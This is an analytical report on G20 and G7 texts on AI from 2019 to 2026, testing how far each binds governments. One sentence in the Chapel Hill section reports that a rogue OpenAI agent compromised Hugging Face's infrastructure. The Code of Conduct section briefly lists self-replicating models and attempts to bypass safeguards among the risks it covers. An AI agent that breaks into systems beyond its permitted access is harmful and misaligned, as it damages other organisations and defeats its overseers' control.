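# What G20 and G7 texts on AI commit governments to

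## The two forums and how to tell a commitment from an aspiration

The G20 (Group of Twenty) and the G7 (Group of Seven) are informal groups of governments whose leaders meet once a year to coordinate policy. Both began with the economy and have since taken on health, climate, security and artificial intelligence. In 2019 the G20 adopted its non-binding AI Principles, drawn from earlier work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 2023 the G7 agreed a Code of Conduct with 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and systems of their time). Ministers and leaders have written a good deal more since, and much of it is hard to classify at first reading because diplomats use the same solemn language for promises, hopes and requests to other people.

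### Who belongs, and what the groups can do

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The European Union takes a full part without counting as one of the seven. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it for annexing Crimea, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, in CFR's *What Does the G7 Do?*

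All seven G7 countries also belong to the G20, alongside Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey, with the EU and the African Union as regional members. Finance ministers and central bankers founded the group in 1999, and national leaders took it over in 2008 during the financial crisis. Its members account for 85 per cent of world output and two-thirds of the world's population. China, India, Brazil and Russia belong to the G20 but not the G7, so even a firmly worded G7 text on AI does not commit them to anything.

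Neither group rests on a treaty. The G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). The G20 has no permanent secretariat or staff either, according to the South African Government's *G20 Presidency* page. In each group, one member holds the presidency for a year. That member sets the agenda, runs the ministerial and technical meetings and hosts the summit. Leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, negotiate most of the text before the summit. In the G20, a "troika" of the previous, present and next hosts provides some continuity. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hands it to the United States for 2027. The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026, and Britain is next.

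A host government has a good deal of discretion. Washington did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who regularly attend, to the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, Reuters reported in *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Its guest list at the end of October also left out South Africa, a full member, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). ISS Africa, a research institute, calls that an unprecedented breach of protocol, since membership should be a matter of consensus. The host may also follow up last year's promises or let them drop, because there is no permanent office to object.

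The G20 decides by consensus, and its agreements do not have the force of international law; carrying them out depends on each state's political will, as CFR's *What Does the G20 Do?* explains. Any member can hold up a sentence it dislikes, so the wording tends towards what the most reluctant government can accept. That may not be much in a group that includes both the United States and China.

### Ranks of text

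A leaders' declaration is a text that heads of state or government agree on at a summit. The G7 usually calls its version a communiqué. A ministerial statement comes from the ministers responsible for a subject. A chair's statement comes from the presiding country alone, when members have not all agreed on the full text.

The rank of those who issue a text affects how much they can promise. Digital ministers can promise what their own ministries control, but they seldom control the budget or the security services, so they need their leaders for anything larger. The G20's trade and digital ministers (2019) closed their *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* by recommending that leaders consider the same topics at the Osaka summit later that month. Whether leaders then repeat, weaken or omit a ministerial promise is evidence of how far it extends beyond those ministries.

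Governments care enough about a text's rank to argue over it. Every G20 summit since 2008 had produced a consensus declaration, but in November 2025 the United States announced that it would oppose anything beyond a chair's statement from the Johannesburg summit, as Fabricius (2025) reported in South Africa's *Daily Maverick*. The United States did not attend, and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, declared that the meeting had reached consensus and issued a joint declaration without it, according to OPB's *G20 summit closes in South Africa after U.S. absence* (2025). Argentina then announced that it had not joined the document either, partly because of its geopolitical passages and partly because it believed the hosts had broken the consensus rule, according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document circulated* (2025). The 2025 text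 therefore has the G20's highest title, although two members never committed to anything in it.

In 2025 and 2026, G7 leaders issued separate statements by subject instead of a final joint communiqué, as CFR notes. A leaders' statement on a single subject still ranks above any ministerial text, such as the declaration that the digital ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May 2026, which appears in the G7 Research Group's *Analysis on the 2026 G7 Evian Summit*. But a higher-ranking text is not always more specific. Ministers sometimes commit to a piece of work by a set date when their leaders say only that they care about the issue.

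### Why both groups borrow from the OECD

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that gathers statistics, compares national policies and drafts standards. Unlike the two forums, it has a founding treaty and a permanent staff. Its members include all the G7 countries but not China, India or Russia. It issued its AI principles as a Recommendation, a form that does not legally bind members but carries an expectation that they will try to follow it.

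The OECD appealed to the G20 in 2019 because it had a finished text that many G20 members had already accepted elsewhere. The G7 needed an administrator, because its presidency rotates every year and could hardly have kept a reporting scheme running. G7 ministers meeting in Italy in March 2024 gave the OECD the job of developing tools to monitor how organisations apply the Code of Conduct, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group. The result, in February 2025, was the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which organisations describe what they do.

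### Five tests

A commitment is a statement that governments will do an identifiable thing, so that others can later check whether they did it. An aspiration states a shared aim or belief without naming an act, actor or date that anyone could check. The most developed method for separating the two comes from the University of Toronto, where researchers have scored G7 governments on their summit promises since 1996 and G20 governments since 2008. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out their rules. These exclude "general statements of aspiration" and require a commitment to be discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future. It must also bind the members themselves, a property the researchers call "we-ness".

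Five questions, which owe a lot to that manual, do the same work for texts on AI:

1. Who must act: governments, companies or nobody in particular?
2. How strong is the verb?
3. Do the governments specify an act and a date?
4. Do they name risks particular to advanced AI, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, or loss of human control?
5. Does anyone check, and does anything follow from failure?

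The Toronto coders accept "we will" and "we should" as commitments but reject "they should". A call on another party counts only if the members control that party. The coders accept "the OECD should" from either group, which seems a little generous for the G20, since some of its members don't belong to the OECD. In AI texts, the other party is very often a company. When governments "call on developers" to test their models, neither the governments nor the developers, who took no part in the negotiations, have promised anything.

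Verbs can be ranked roughly by how strongly they commit a government. "Will", "commit" and "pledge" are the strongest. "Encourage", "support" and "promote" fall in the middle, where the coders decide by context. "Aim to" also belongs there, because a government that fails can still say it tried. "Recognise", "note" (or "take note") and "welcome" do not commit governments to anything.

Some evidence suggests that the ladder measures something real. John Kirton and Jessica Rapson, in work from 2020 that the Global Governance Program summarises, coded the verbs in more than 200 G20 commitments and found that their strength predicted compliance better than any other candidate cause they tried. The manual also lists 29 G20 climate commitments with their scores. Those with strong verbs average about 81 per cent compliance and those with weak verbs about 61. Individual scores vary widely, though.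 One promise that began "we are committed to support" scored 13 per cent, while one that used "we reiterate our commitment" scored 85. The figures also don't show that strong verbs cause compliance, since leaders may write "will" where they have already decided to act. Rapson and Kirton (2024) conclude that outside factors largely drive performance.

A strong verb commits a government to little unless it is attached to a substantive act, and a deadline adds little if the verb is weak. The G20 ministers gave an example of each problem in 2019, neither of them about AI. They wrote that the G20 "will share good practices" on digital industrial policy, which is firm but undated and requires very little of a government. They also encouraged the goal of universal and affordable internet access by 2025, which has a deadline but obliges no one to meet it. The Toronto researchers also distinguish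 an instrument, meaning a measure under a government's direct control, from an outcome, which depends on others as well. Safe AI is an outcome, while paying for a laboratory that tests AI models is an instrument, and a reader can check in a year or two whether the money arrived.

The fourth question is about a commitment's subject rather than its quality. Governments could promise to train a million teachers to use AI by 2028, publish the count every year, and pass the other four tests without committing to anything about a model that helps someone culture a pathogen. General words such as "risks", "safety" and "security" do not settle the question, because they cover a biased hiring program as well as a loss of control over AI.

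Finally, the Toronto coders distinguish a request to collect data on an issue from a request to monitor whether members kept their word. An international count of AI accidents, for instance, would be useful but would not show whether any government had done what it promised. Likewise, a scheme under which companies report on themselves may be a real form of monitoring, but it monitors companies rather than governments.

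Two invented sentences show the tests at work. The first could appear in almost any communiqué:

> We recognise the importance of safe and trustworthy AI and encourage all stakeholders to work together to address its risks.

"All stakeholders" takes in everyone and so singles out no one. The verbs are "recognise" and "encourage". Working together is not an act that anybody could find missing, there is no date, the risks could be any risks, and nobody checks. A government could do nothing at all for ten years without contradicting the sentence. Compare:

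> By 30 June 2027 each of our governments will test at least one advanced AI model for its capacity to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and we ask the OECD to publish by the end of that year which of us have done so.

This sentence requires governments to act, uses the verb "will", states the act and the deadline plainly, addresses a risk that advanced AI raises, and has an outside body report on the governments by name. The only penalty for failure is a gap in a published list. The commitment is checkable but less ambitious than it looks, because one test of one model would satisfy it and no government would have to act on the result. If "each of our governments will" became "we call on developers to", the date and the risk would remain, but the governments' own commitment would be reduced to requesting a list.

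### Non-binding does not mean unmonitored

Neither invented sentence would be legally binding, but governments can agree to have a voluntary commitment monitored, as the G20 has done outside AI. Its members have asked the World Trade Organization, the OECD and the UN's trade and development body to track their protectionist measures, and some have submitted their fossil fuel subsidies to peer review. A policy paper for T20 Brasil, the think-tank network attached to Brazil's G20 presidency, lists these arrangements and adds that independent assessments put members' average compliance with their commitments at 71 per cent. Members complied to that extent even though no court could enforce the commitments. Governments could therefore have included a date or a reviewer in a text on AI while keeping it voluntary.

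People who think such texts matter argue mainly that they expect laws and technical standards to borrow the wording. Stan (2026) writes in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the G20 cannot compel anybody, but that the language it agrees becomes the reference point national governments cite when they act at home. This is plausible but hard to prove in a given case, because a law that resembles the G20 AI Principles may have taken its phrasing straight from the OECD, as the G20 did. The effort governments put into these texts is perhaps better evidence. The United States went to the G20's technology meeting in September 2026 to press other members not to set up new bodies for governing AI, which would be an odd use of diplomatic effort if the resulting text made no difference. The forums have also produced lasting institutions, including the Financial Stability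 Board, which the G20 created in 2009.

But these commitments are not binding. CAIDP welcomed the G7's work on AI as progress, but told the leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity they need to protect their rights, and that enforceable law should follow. The G20's history gives this objection some support, even where the drafting was good. In 2014 its leaders adopted a plan to raise their combined output by an extra 2.1 per cent by 2018. They missed the target, as CFR records, and anyone could see this because they had given a figure.

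## What the G20 has agreed on AI, 2019 to 2026

The G20 AI Principles come from a meeting of trade and digital ministers in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The ministers annexed five principles and five recommendations to their statement, and took almost every word of them from the OECD text. Most of the few differences reduce what governments are expected to do.

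### The 2019 Principles and what the ministers left out

The five principles mainly concern "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life. These actors should aim for outcomes that benefit people and the planet. They should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". They should disclose enough for people to know when they are dealing with AI and to challenge a decision that harms them. Their systems should be robust and secure, so that they "do not pose unreasonable safety risk" even under foreseeable misuse. The actors should also keep traceable records, manage risks throughout a system's life, and be accountable for following all five principles.

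Under the five recommendations, governments should consider long-term investment in research and open data, foster the infrastructure that AI needs, review their rules and allow testing in controlled settings, prepare workers for a changing labour market, and cooperate with each other, including on technical standards and ways of measuring AI.

In the annex's opening sentence, the G20 "supports" the principles, which set out duties for developers and users of AI, but only "takes note of" the recommendations, which set out duties for governments. In the body of the statement, the ministers were "committed to a human-centered approach to AI", guided by principles that they described in the same sentence as non-binding.

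The OECD recommended that governments adhering to its text "promote and implement" the principles, and it instructed its digital policy committee to monitor implementation and report within five years. The G20 ministers left out both provisions. They had no standing committee to instruct, but they could have asked the OECD to report to them. On monitoring, they kept only a line that governments should "gather the evidence base to assess progress in the implementation of these principles", and that line is in the recommendations, which the G20 only noted.

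The omission matters more for some countries than for others. The OECD's 2020 copy of the Recommendation lists thirteen of the G20's nineteen member countries, including Argentina and Brazil, as adherents, so they had accepted its monitoring anyway. It does not list China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia or South Africa, which had agreed only to the version without monitoring.

The OECD (2024) checked whether adherents were implementing the Recommendation and collected their views on the top risks of advanced AI systems. It concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation, but the committee that reached this conclusion had also proposed the text.

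The OECD also revised the Recommendation in November 2023, changing the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In May 2024 it added language on intentional misuse and a new clause under which mechanisms should exist, where appropriate, for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This clause is the closest the principles come to addressing the loss of human control over AI. The G20 adopted none of these changes, and its annex still has the 2019 wording. Ministers who mentioned "the G20 AI Principles" in 2026 were therefore referring to a text that predates ChatGPT.

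### From Osaka to Johannesburg

Three weeks after the Tsukuba meeting, G20 leaders in Osaka wrote that they "commit" to human-centred AI and "welcome" the Principles, which they too described as non-binding. This raised the Principles' status without adding to their content. Although "commit" is a strong verb, no one could check a year later whether a government had taken a human-centred approach.

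The wording became firmer under Saudi Arabia's presidency. In July 2020 the G20's digital ministers declared support for both the principles and the recommendations, which had been treated unequally the year before. They wrote that they "each commit to advance the G20 AI Principles", which puts the obligation on each government separately. But they added "in accordance with national priorities", so every government can decide what advancing the principles involves.

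The ministers also attached examples of national AI policies, which they noted "as a first step". The Saudi presidency, with help from the OECD, had asked countries to choose which of their own policies advanced the Principles. The examples include national AI strategies, ethics guidelines, self-assessment guides and research grants. Their inclusion "does not imply endorsement", and the compilers admitted that few of the policies had existed long enough to evaluate. This is the closest the G20's digital track has come to examining what its members do about AI. But a country that chooses its own examples is unlikely to submit a failure, so the exercise showcased policies more than it monitored them.

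In November the leaders undertook in the G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020) to "continue to promote multi-stakeholder discussions" on innovation and human-centred AI, "taking note of" the policy examples. They did not repeat their ministers' commitment that each country would advance the Principles.

Leaders used stronger wording in Rome in 2021, writing that they "will advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups, as quoted in the G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022). The word "implementation" was new in a leaders' text on AI. It allowed outside researchers to score compliance with the commitment, although the leaders named no measure or date. At their meeting in Trieste that August, the G20's digital ministers had annexed another set of policy examples, this time on helping small firms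 and start-ups adopt AI.

TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted passages on digital issues from the Bali declaration of November 2022. In them, the leaders "acknowledge" the importance of countering disinformation and cyber threats and "remain committed to" enabling cross-border data flows. None of the quoted passages is about AI.

At the New Delhi summit in September 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the leaders reaffirmed the 2019 Principles and added a position on regulation. The software company Ground Labs quotes them as saying they "will pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that takes the risks into account. The risks Ground Labs picks out from the declaration are bias and discrimination, which were familiar well before advanced AI.

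Brazil was the next host. When the G20's digital ministers met in Maceió in September 2024, one of their four subjects was AI "for inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction". G20 leaders made commitments on AI in Rio de Janeiro that November, and the leaders' summit a year later recalled them alongside those from New Delhi.

In 2025 South Africa set up a G20 task force on AI. The chair's statement of 30 September from the G20's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development* (2025) noted the importance of optimising AI's benefits "whilst mitigating risks". The digital ministers' meeting had also ended in a chair's statement a day earlier, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), so neither meeting produced a text that every member had agreed to. In November the leaders in Johannesburg welcomed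 the task force's work and reaffirmed the AI Principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). At the summit India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, went further and called for a global compact against the misuse of AI, with strong oversight and restrictions on deepfakes, crime and terrorism, Outlook India reported. The United States, which has the most advanced AI developers under its jurisdiction, did not attend and so was not part of the reaffirmation.

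### Chapel Hill, September 2026

The United States took over the presidency and held an Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said every G20 member, including China and Russia, had endorsed the outcome, according to the Bloomberg report *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (The Star, 2026). The ministers described themselves slightly more narrowly, as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

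The G20's Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026) "acknowledge[s] the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". Earlier G20 texts welcomed the Principles, supported them, promised to implement them and reaffirmed them. "Acknowledge" is weaker, because it only recognises that the Principles exist.

"Recognize" appears more than twenty times in the statement. The ministers use the stronger "will" when they commit to pursue practical measures to deploy AI in public services, ensure that people develop skills for an AI-powered job market, and engage the private sector on supply chains. They set no dates or funding amounts. They mention the risks of technology only in general terms, such as "protecting our peoples from risks", and do not mention biological or cyber attacks, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The nearest they come to testing advanced models is to "encourage"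 members to "advance measurement science for AI". They also affirm that consumers will decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. Consumers may well do so, but their choices reveal very little about whether a model would help somebody else break into a hospital's network.

The ministers had heard about such risks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked G20 officials at the meeting to set up safety tests for AI systems, according to the Reuters report in Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). A rogue OpenAI agent had recently compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. In the host country, the White House had finalised, but not published, a voluntary framework for reviewing some frontier models before their release, as Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against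 G20 backdrop* (2026) reported. Officials could have access to a model for up to 30 days. The agreed text includes none of this and does not invite other governments to adopt similar measures.

A separate document, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), sets out how governments should treat new technology from the laboratory to the market. It contains 24 aims and never mentions AI by name. All 24 follow the words "We aim to", and many of them concern research funding, procurement and permits. The ones that bear on AI regulation are near the end:

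- Governments aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", so that a medical regulator, for example, would handle AI in medicine.
- They aim to confine any new regulation to novel issues that existing law cannot adequately address.
- In weighing a rule, they aim to consider what people lose if adoption comes late or not at all, "among other factors".

The last aim mentions the harm that delay can do but not the harm of releasing something dangerous too early. The preference for sector rules is also rather poorly suited to advanced AI, because a general-purpose model has no sector until someone uses it. A government that wanted to regulate such models could still cite the second aim and argue that their dangers are novel issues that existing law does not cover.

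Neither the Carolina Principles nor the statement contains a sentence about new bodies for overseeing AI, although The Star reported that the Principles call on countries to avoid creating them. The United States had come to the meeting to argue against such bodies. The ministers "call on members to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions. The United States secured a general preference for existing rules and national control, but a country can still create an AI regulator without breaking its commitments. According to Stan, Canada had signalled before the meeting that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Resistance of that kind may explain the many qualifying phrases, such as "where appropriate".

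The remaining two texts are about jobs. In the G20 AI Prosperity Objectives (2026), ministers say they "will promote access to AI skills development", but they only "will seek to" carry out nine specific measures, among them expanding apprenticeships, AI literacy and training for teachers. The accompanying pledge, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), is a template, barely a page long, for companies, universities and research institutions to sign. Signatories promise that they "will, on a voluntary basis, invest in workforce training", with no minimum amount.

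### The finance ministers' alternative

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, in the same state, on 31 August and 1 September 2026. Unlike the digital ministers, they have the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The FSB issues recommendations and then monitors whether its members carry them out, partly through peer reviews.

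In the G20 chair's statement (2026) from Asheville, the ministers looked forward to the final version of an FSB paper on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI. They also awaited a review of how well the FSB monitors the implementation of its recommendations. By contrast, nobody has a G20 mandate to ask whether members apply the AI Principles, seven years after the G20 agreed on them.

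The finance track has yet to make a monitored commitment on advanced AI. The phrase "look forward to" does not commit governments to any action, and the ministers did not say that the FSB would check who follows its AI practices. They were also more guarded than the FSB's own chair, who told them that week that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, as Stan reported. A briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), lists this as a warning about frontier AI. In describing the risks from AI, the ministers' statement refers only to "potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks", and the same sentence recommends AI as a defence in cyber security. Elsewhere the ministers do name one specific abuse, which is fraudsters exploiting AI.

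A footnote records that all members present agreed to the statement except China, which objected to paragraphs 4, 10, 11 and 13. Those paragraphs concern the state of the world economy and energy trade, global trade imbalances, and sovereign debt. China accepted every paragraph on AI, including the one on the FSB.

### Whether breadth requires vagueness

Defenders of the G20's wording usually argue that China and the United States would not both support a sharper text. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said something close to this after Chapel Hill. She wanted governments to prepare together for attacks by rogue AI models, but told Bloomberg that "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries". The argument has some merit. In the same week, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert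 control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for withholding its most powerful models from China. The US government had briefly barred foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. Beijing could see a sentence about dangerous capabilities as a justification for keeping those models from Chinese users, even if everyone else thought it sensible.

Yet the same countries have made much firmer statements about other technologies. In the Riyadh declaration of 2020, G20 leaders said that no global stablecoins, a kind of private digital currency, "should commence operation until all relevant legal, regulatory and oversight requirements" had been met. China, Russia and the United States all agreed to this condition on release before the product was in wide use. In the preceding paragraph, the leaders asked the FSB to report to them every year on progress with cross-border payments. The same condition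 applied to advanced AI models would be stronger than anything the G20 has agreed on AI. Finance is an easier case because regulators already had legal powers over payments and a permanent body to do the reporting. But governments built those arrangements over time, and they could begin to build something similar for AI.

Disagreement is also a poor explanation for vagueness where members agree. No G20 government opposes training teachers to use AI, yet the Prosperity Objectives contain no number, deadline or reporting requirement. Where members do disagree, one country can record its objection to specific paragraphs while the others keep the stronger text, as at Asheville. The drawback is that this produces a chair's statement instead of a full consensus, which the United States evidently thought acceptable for finance.

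The host's own wishes probably explain more. The US government came to Chapel Hill to discourage new regulation, and David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, told the ministers that he opposed a new regulatory body for AI. Washington at least partly wanted a text without obligations on advanced AI, so the result can hardly count as a concession to Beijing. Lutnick called it "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), but agreement was easier to reach because the text requires so little of anyone.

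The Carolina Principles go to the leaders for formal adoption at the Miami summit. It is uncertain how much else on AI will appear beside them. After talks in June, two delegation members said the United States wanted to limit the leaders' declaration to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and trade (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). Separately, Virkkunen said in Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) that the EU was drawing up its own framework for testing advanced models before release and discussing the subject with its G7 partners.

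## The G7 Code of Conduct and what G7 governments promised around it

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, G7 leaders issued a communiqué telling ministers to set up a working group on generative AI. They called this work the Hiroshima AI Process. Within six months it led to the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct, which describe the dangers of the most capable models in far more detail than the G20's 2019 Principles.

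### From Hiroshima to the Code

In a statement on 7 September 2023, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed a package for their leaders. It included an OECD report on the risks and opportunities that G7 members saw in generative AI. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the Principles and the Code and called on developers to commit to applying the Code. The two texts have the same 11 headings, but the Code has more detail on what to do under each.

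The leaders also told their ministers to speed up work on a wider policy framework and to write a work plan, both by the end of the year. The ministers produced both on 1 December in a G7 (2023) statement, which also extended the principles to everyone who deploys or uses advanced AI. Instructions in these texts rarely have a named actor, a deadline and a visible result. This one had all three, though the result was more documents.

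### The 11 actions

All 11 actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* are for developers to carry out. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the code as applying mainly to the private sector rather than to government. Universities and public bodies may also endorse it, so a state laboratory that trained its own model could sign up. But none of the actions requires a government to regulate, inspect or pay for anything.

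| Purpose | What developers should do |
| --- | --- |
| Find and reduce risks | (1) Test for risks and reduce them, before and after release. (2) Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse once a system is in use. |
| Inform others | (3) Publish each system's capabilities and limits. (4) Share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers. |
| Manage the organisation | (5) Adopt and disclose risk management policies. (6) Protect models and data from hackers, thieves and disloyal staff. |
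| Handle content and data | (7) Help users identify AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks. (11) Manage training data and protect personal data and intellectual property. |
| Direct research and investment | (8) Give priority to safety research. (9) Build systems that help with problems such as climate change and disease. (10) Help to write technical standards and use them. |

The Code is fairly concrete on testing. Developers should combine their own tests with independent external tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. They should test in secure environments at several points in a system's life, especially before release, and document what they did.

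The Code then lists the dangers to consider. The first is that a model could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for non-state actors. Another is offensive cyber capability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, though the Code notes that the same skill can help defenders. The list also includes models that copy themselves or train other models, control of critical infrastructure, bias, disinformation and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The Code does not use the phrase "loss of control", but a model that copied itself without permission would be an obvious example.

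The governments wrote that "Organizations commit to devote attention" to the risks on this list, "as appropriate", wording a promise for organisations to make later. The phrase "devote attention" does not specify what a developer should do if a test goes badly. The Code's preamble says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it sets no threshold, and each company decides for itself what is substantial.

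Incident reporting has a similar gap. Developers should keep records of the incidents reported to them, and the G7 encourages them to consider paying outsiders who find flaws. They should also share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, including with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". But the Code doesn't define an incident, set a deadline or name an office to receive reports, so a company could reasonably claim to have complied if it told one ministry of its choice six months after the event.

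Action 6 deals with model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's supervision. Developers should therefore keep weights in a secure environment with limited access, run a programme to detect insider threats and review their security regularly. The Code leaves the level of protection to "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

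Action 3 is the easiest for outsiders to check. It calls for a transparency report on every significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. Anyone can see whether a company has published the report, although the company may dispute whether a release was significant.

### What the governments took on themselves

The governments' main undertaking is in the Code's preamble, where they "commit to develop proposals", in consultation with the OECD and others, for monitoring tools that would help organisations stay accountable. Despite the strong verb, they promise only to draft proposals. In the next sentence, they say they "may explore to develop" effective monitoring mechanisms. In their version of 1 December, the ministers make the same promise, beginning with "We will". Neither version gives a date.

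The G7 governments promised little else. The leaders said that both texts would be reviewed "as necessary". The preamble reminds states of their existing obligations under human rights law. It also tells companies to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". That clause only describes what governments were supposedly doing in the meantime, though it could be mistaken for a promise to legislate.

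The G7 governments carried out their main promise and went beyond it. By March 2024, at Trento in Italy, the ministers had moved from speaking only of proposals to speaking of tools to "identify, develop, and introduce", as CAIDP quotes them. In June, G7 leaders meeting in Apulia reaffirmed their commitment to develop the Reporting Framework with the OECD. The OECD tested it that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries. The ministers discussed the findings at Cernobbio in October and, in CAIDP's summary, committed to advancing the framework by the end of the year. The OECD launched it on 7 February 2025. That was five weeks late if "advancing" meant launching, but the word could also mean continuing the work, a commitment that would have been hard to break.

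G7 governments made an identifiable promise about advanced AI, to have companies monitored with the companies' consent, and kept it within 16 months. They set up no comparable monitoring of themselves.

### Adoption takes over, 2025

Canada's presidency shifted the emphasis to getting businesses to adopt AI. A roadmap for this was the centrepiece of *AI for Prosperity*, the leaders' statement from Kananaskis in June 2025. In the roadmap, the leaders "plan to" use the Hiroshima AI Process "to foster trust". The purpose of building trust here was commercial, since firms are slow to buy systems they do not trust.

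The G7 (2025) industry and digital ministers took the same approach in Montréal on 9 December. They had completed some work of their own, including a guide to AI adoption for small firms and a network of officials who use AI in government. The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) presents the guide as a response to the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis. On the Code, the ministers "recognize" the role of the Reporting Framework and "encourage the OECD to explore opportunities" to make participation easier by helping readers to understand the reports. This wording requires no action from the OECD or from the ministers themselves. Their passages on AI do not mention weapons, cyber attacks or self-replicating models.

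On the same day, the Canadian presidency published a country-by-country account of how members were implementing the adoption roadmap. CAIDP lists it among the documents of the Hiroshima AI Process because one part concerns trust. G7 governments were evidently willing to report publicly on their own performance when it concerned adoption.

The G7 also changed its description of the AI it wanted, from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in 2023 to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" in Montréal and again in Paris in 2026. The omission of "safe" may not mean much, since ministers put the dangers back into the text in Paris.

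### Paris and Evian, 2026

G7 digital ministers adopted their declaration in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026). The United States and the EU both took part, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). The ministers "recognize" that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyber attacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, but they leave out nuclear weapons, which were on the Code's list. They also "commend" the revised Reporting Framework, which others produced.

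When the British government published the G7 (2026) declaration, it described the text as setting out "commitments" on AI safety. The only real commitment is that ministers "will initiate discussions" during France's presidency on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They promised to involve the OECD and members of an international network of government bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI. This commitment has a firm verb, a subject and a deadline, since the presidency ends with the year, but it only requires ministers to start discussions.

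The leaders met at Evian in mid-June, days after the US order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. Anthropic responded by suspending access for all its customers, Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due at a working lunch with the leaders on 17 June. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the lunch to propose a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but nothing binding came of it. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

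The G7 leaders put their agreement in a single paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). Citing the rapid advance of frontier models, they "ask" their finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI, including in finance. They also ask the G7's cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, to improve information sharing and identify best practices "as appropriate". iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported a stronger instruction than the leaders gave, saying they would "task" officials with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability.

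These requests go to people whom the leaders direct, so they count as government undertakings, unlike a call on companies. But the leaders set no date and asked for no report. The expert group had already covered some of this when it encouraged authorities to monitor developments in AI and deal with the cyber risks (G7 CEG, 2025).

In the same statement, the leaders call on the International Monetary Fund and the OECD to "monitor and report on" how the domestic policies of major economies contribute to global imbalances. They could have similarly asked the OECD to report on what each G7 government does to test frontier AI models.

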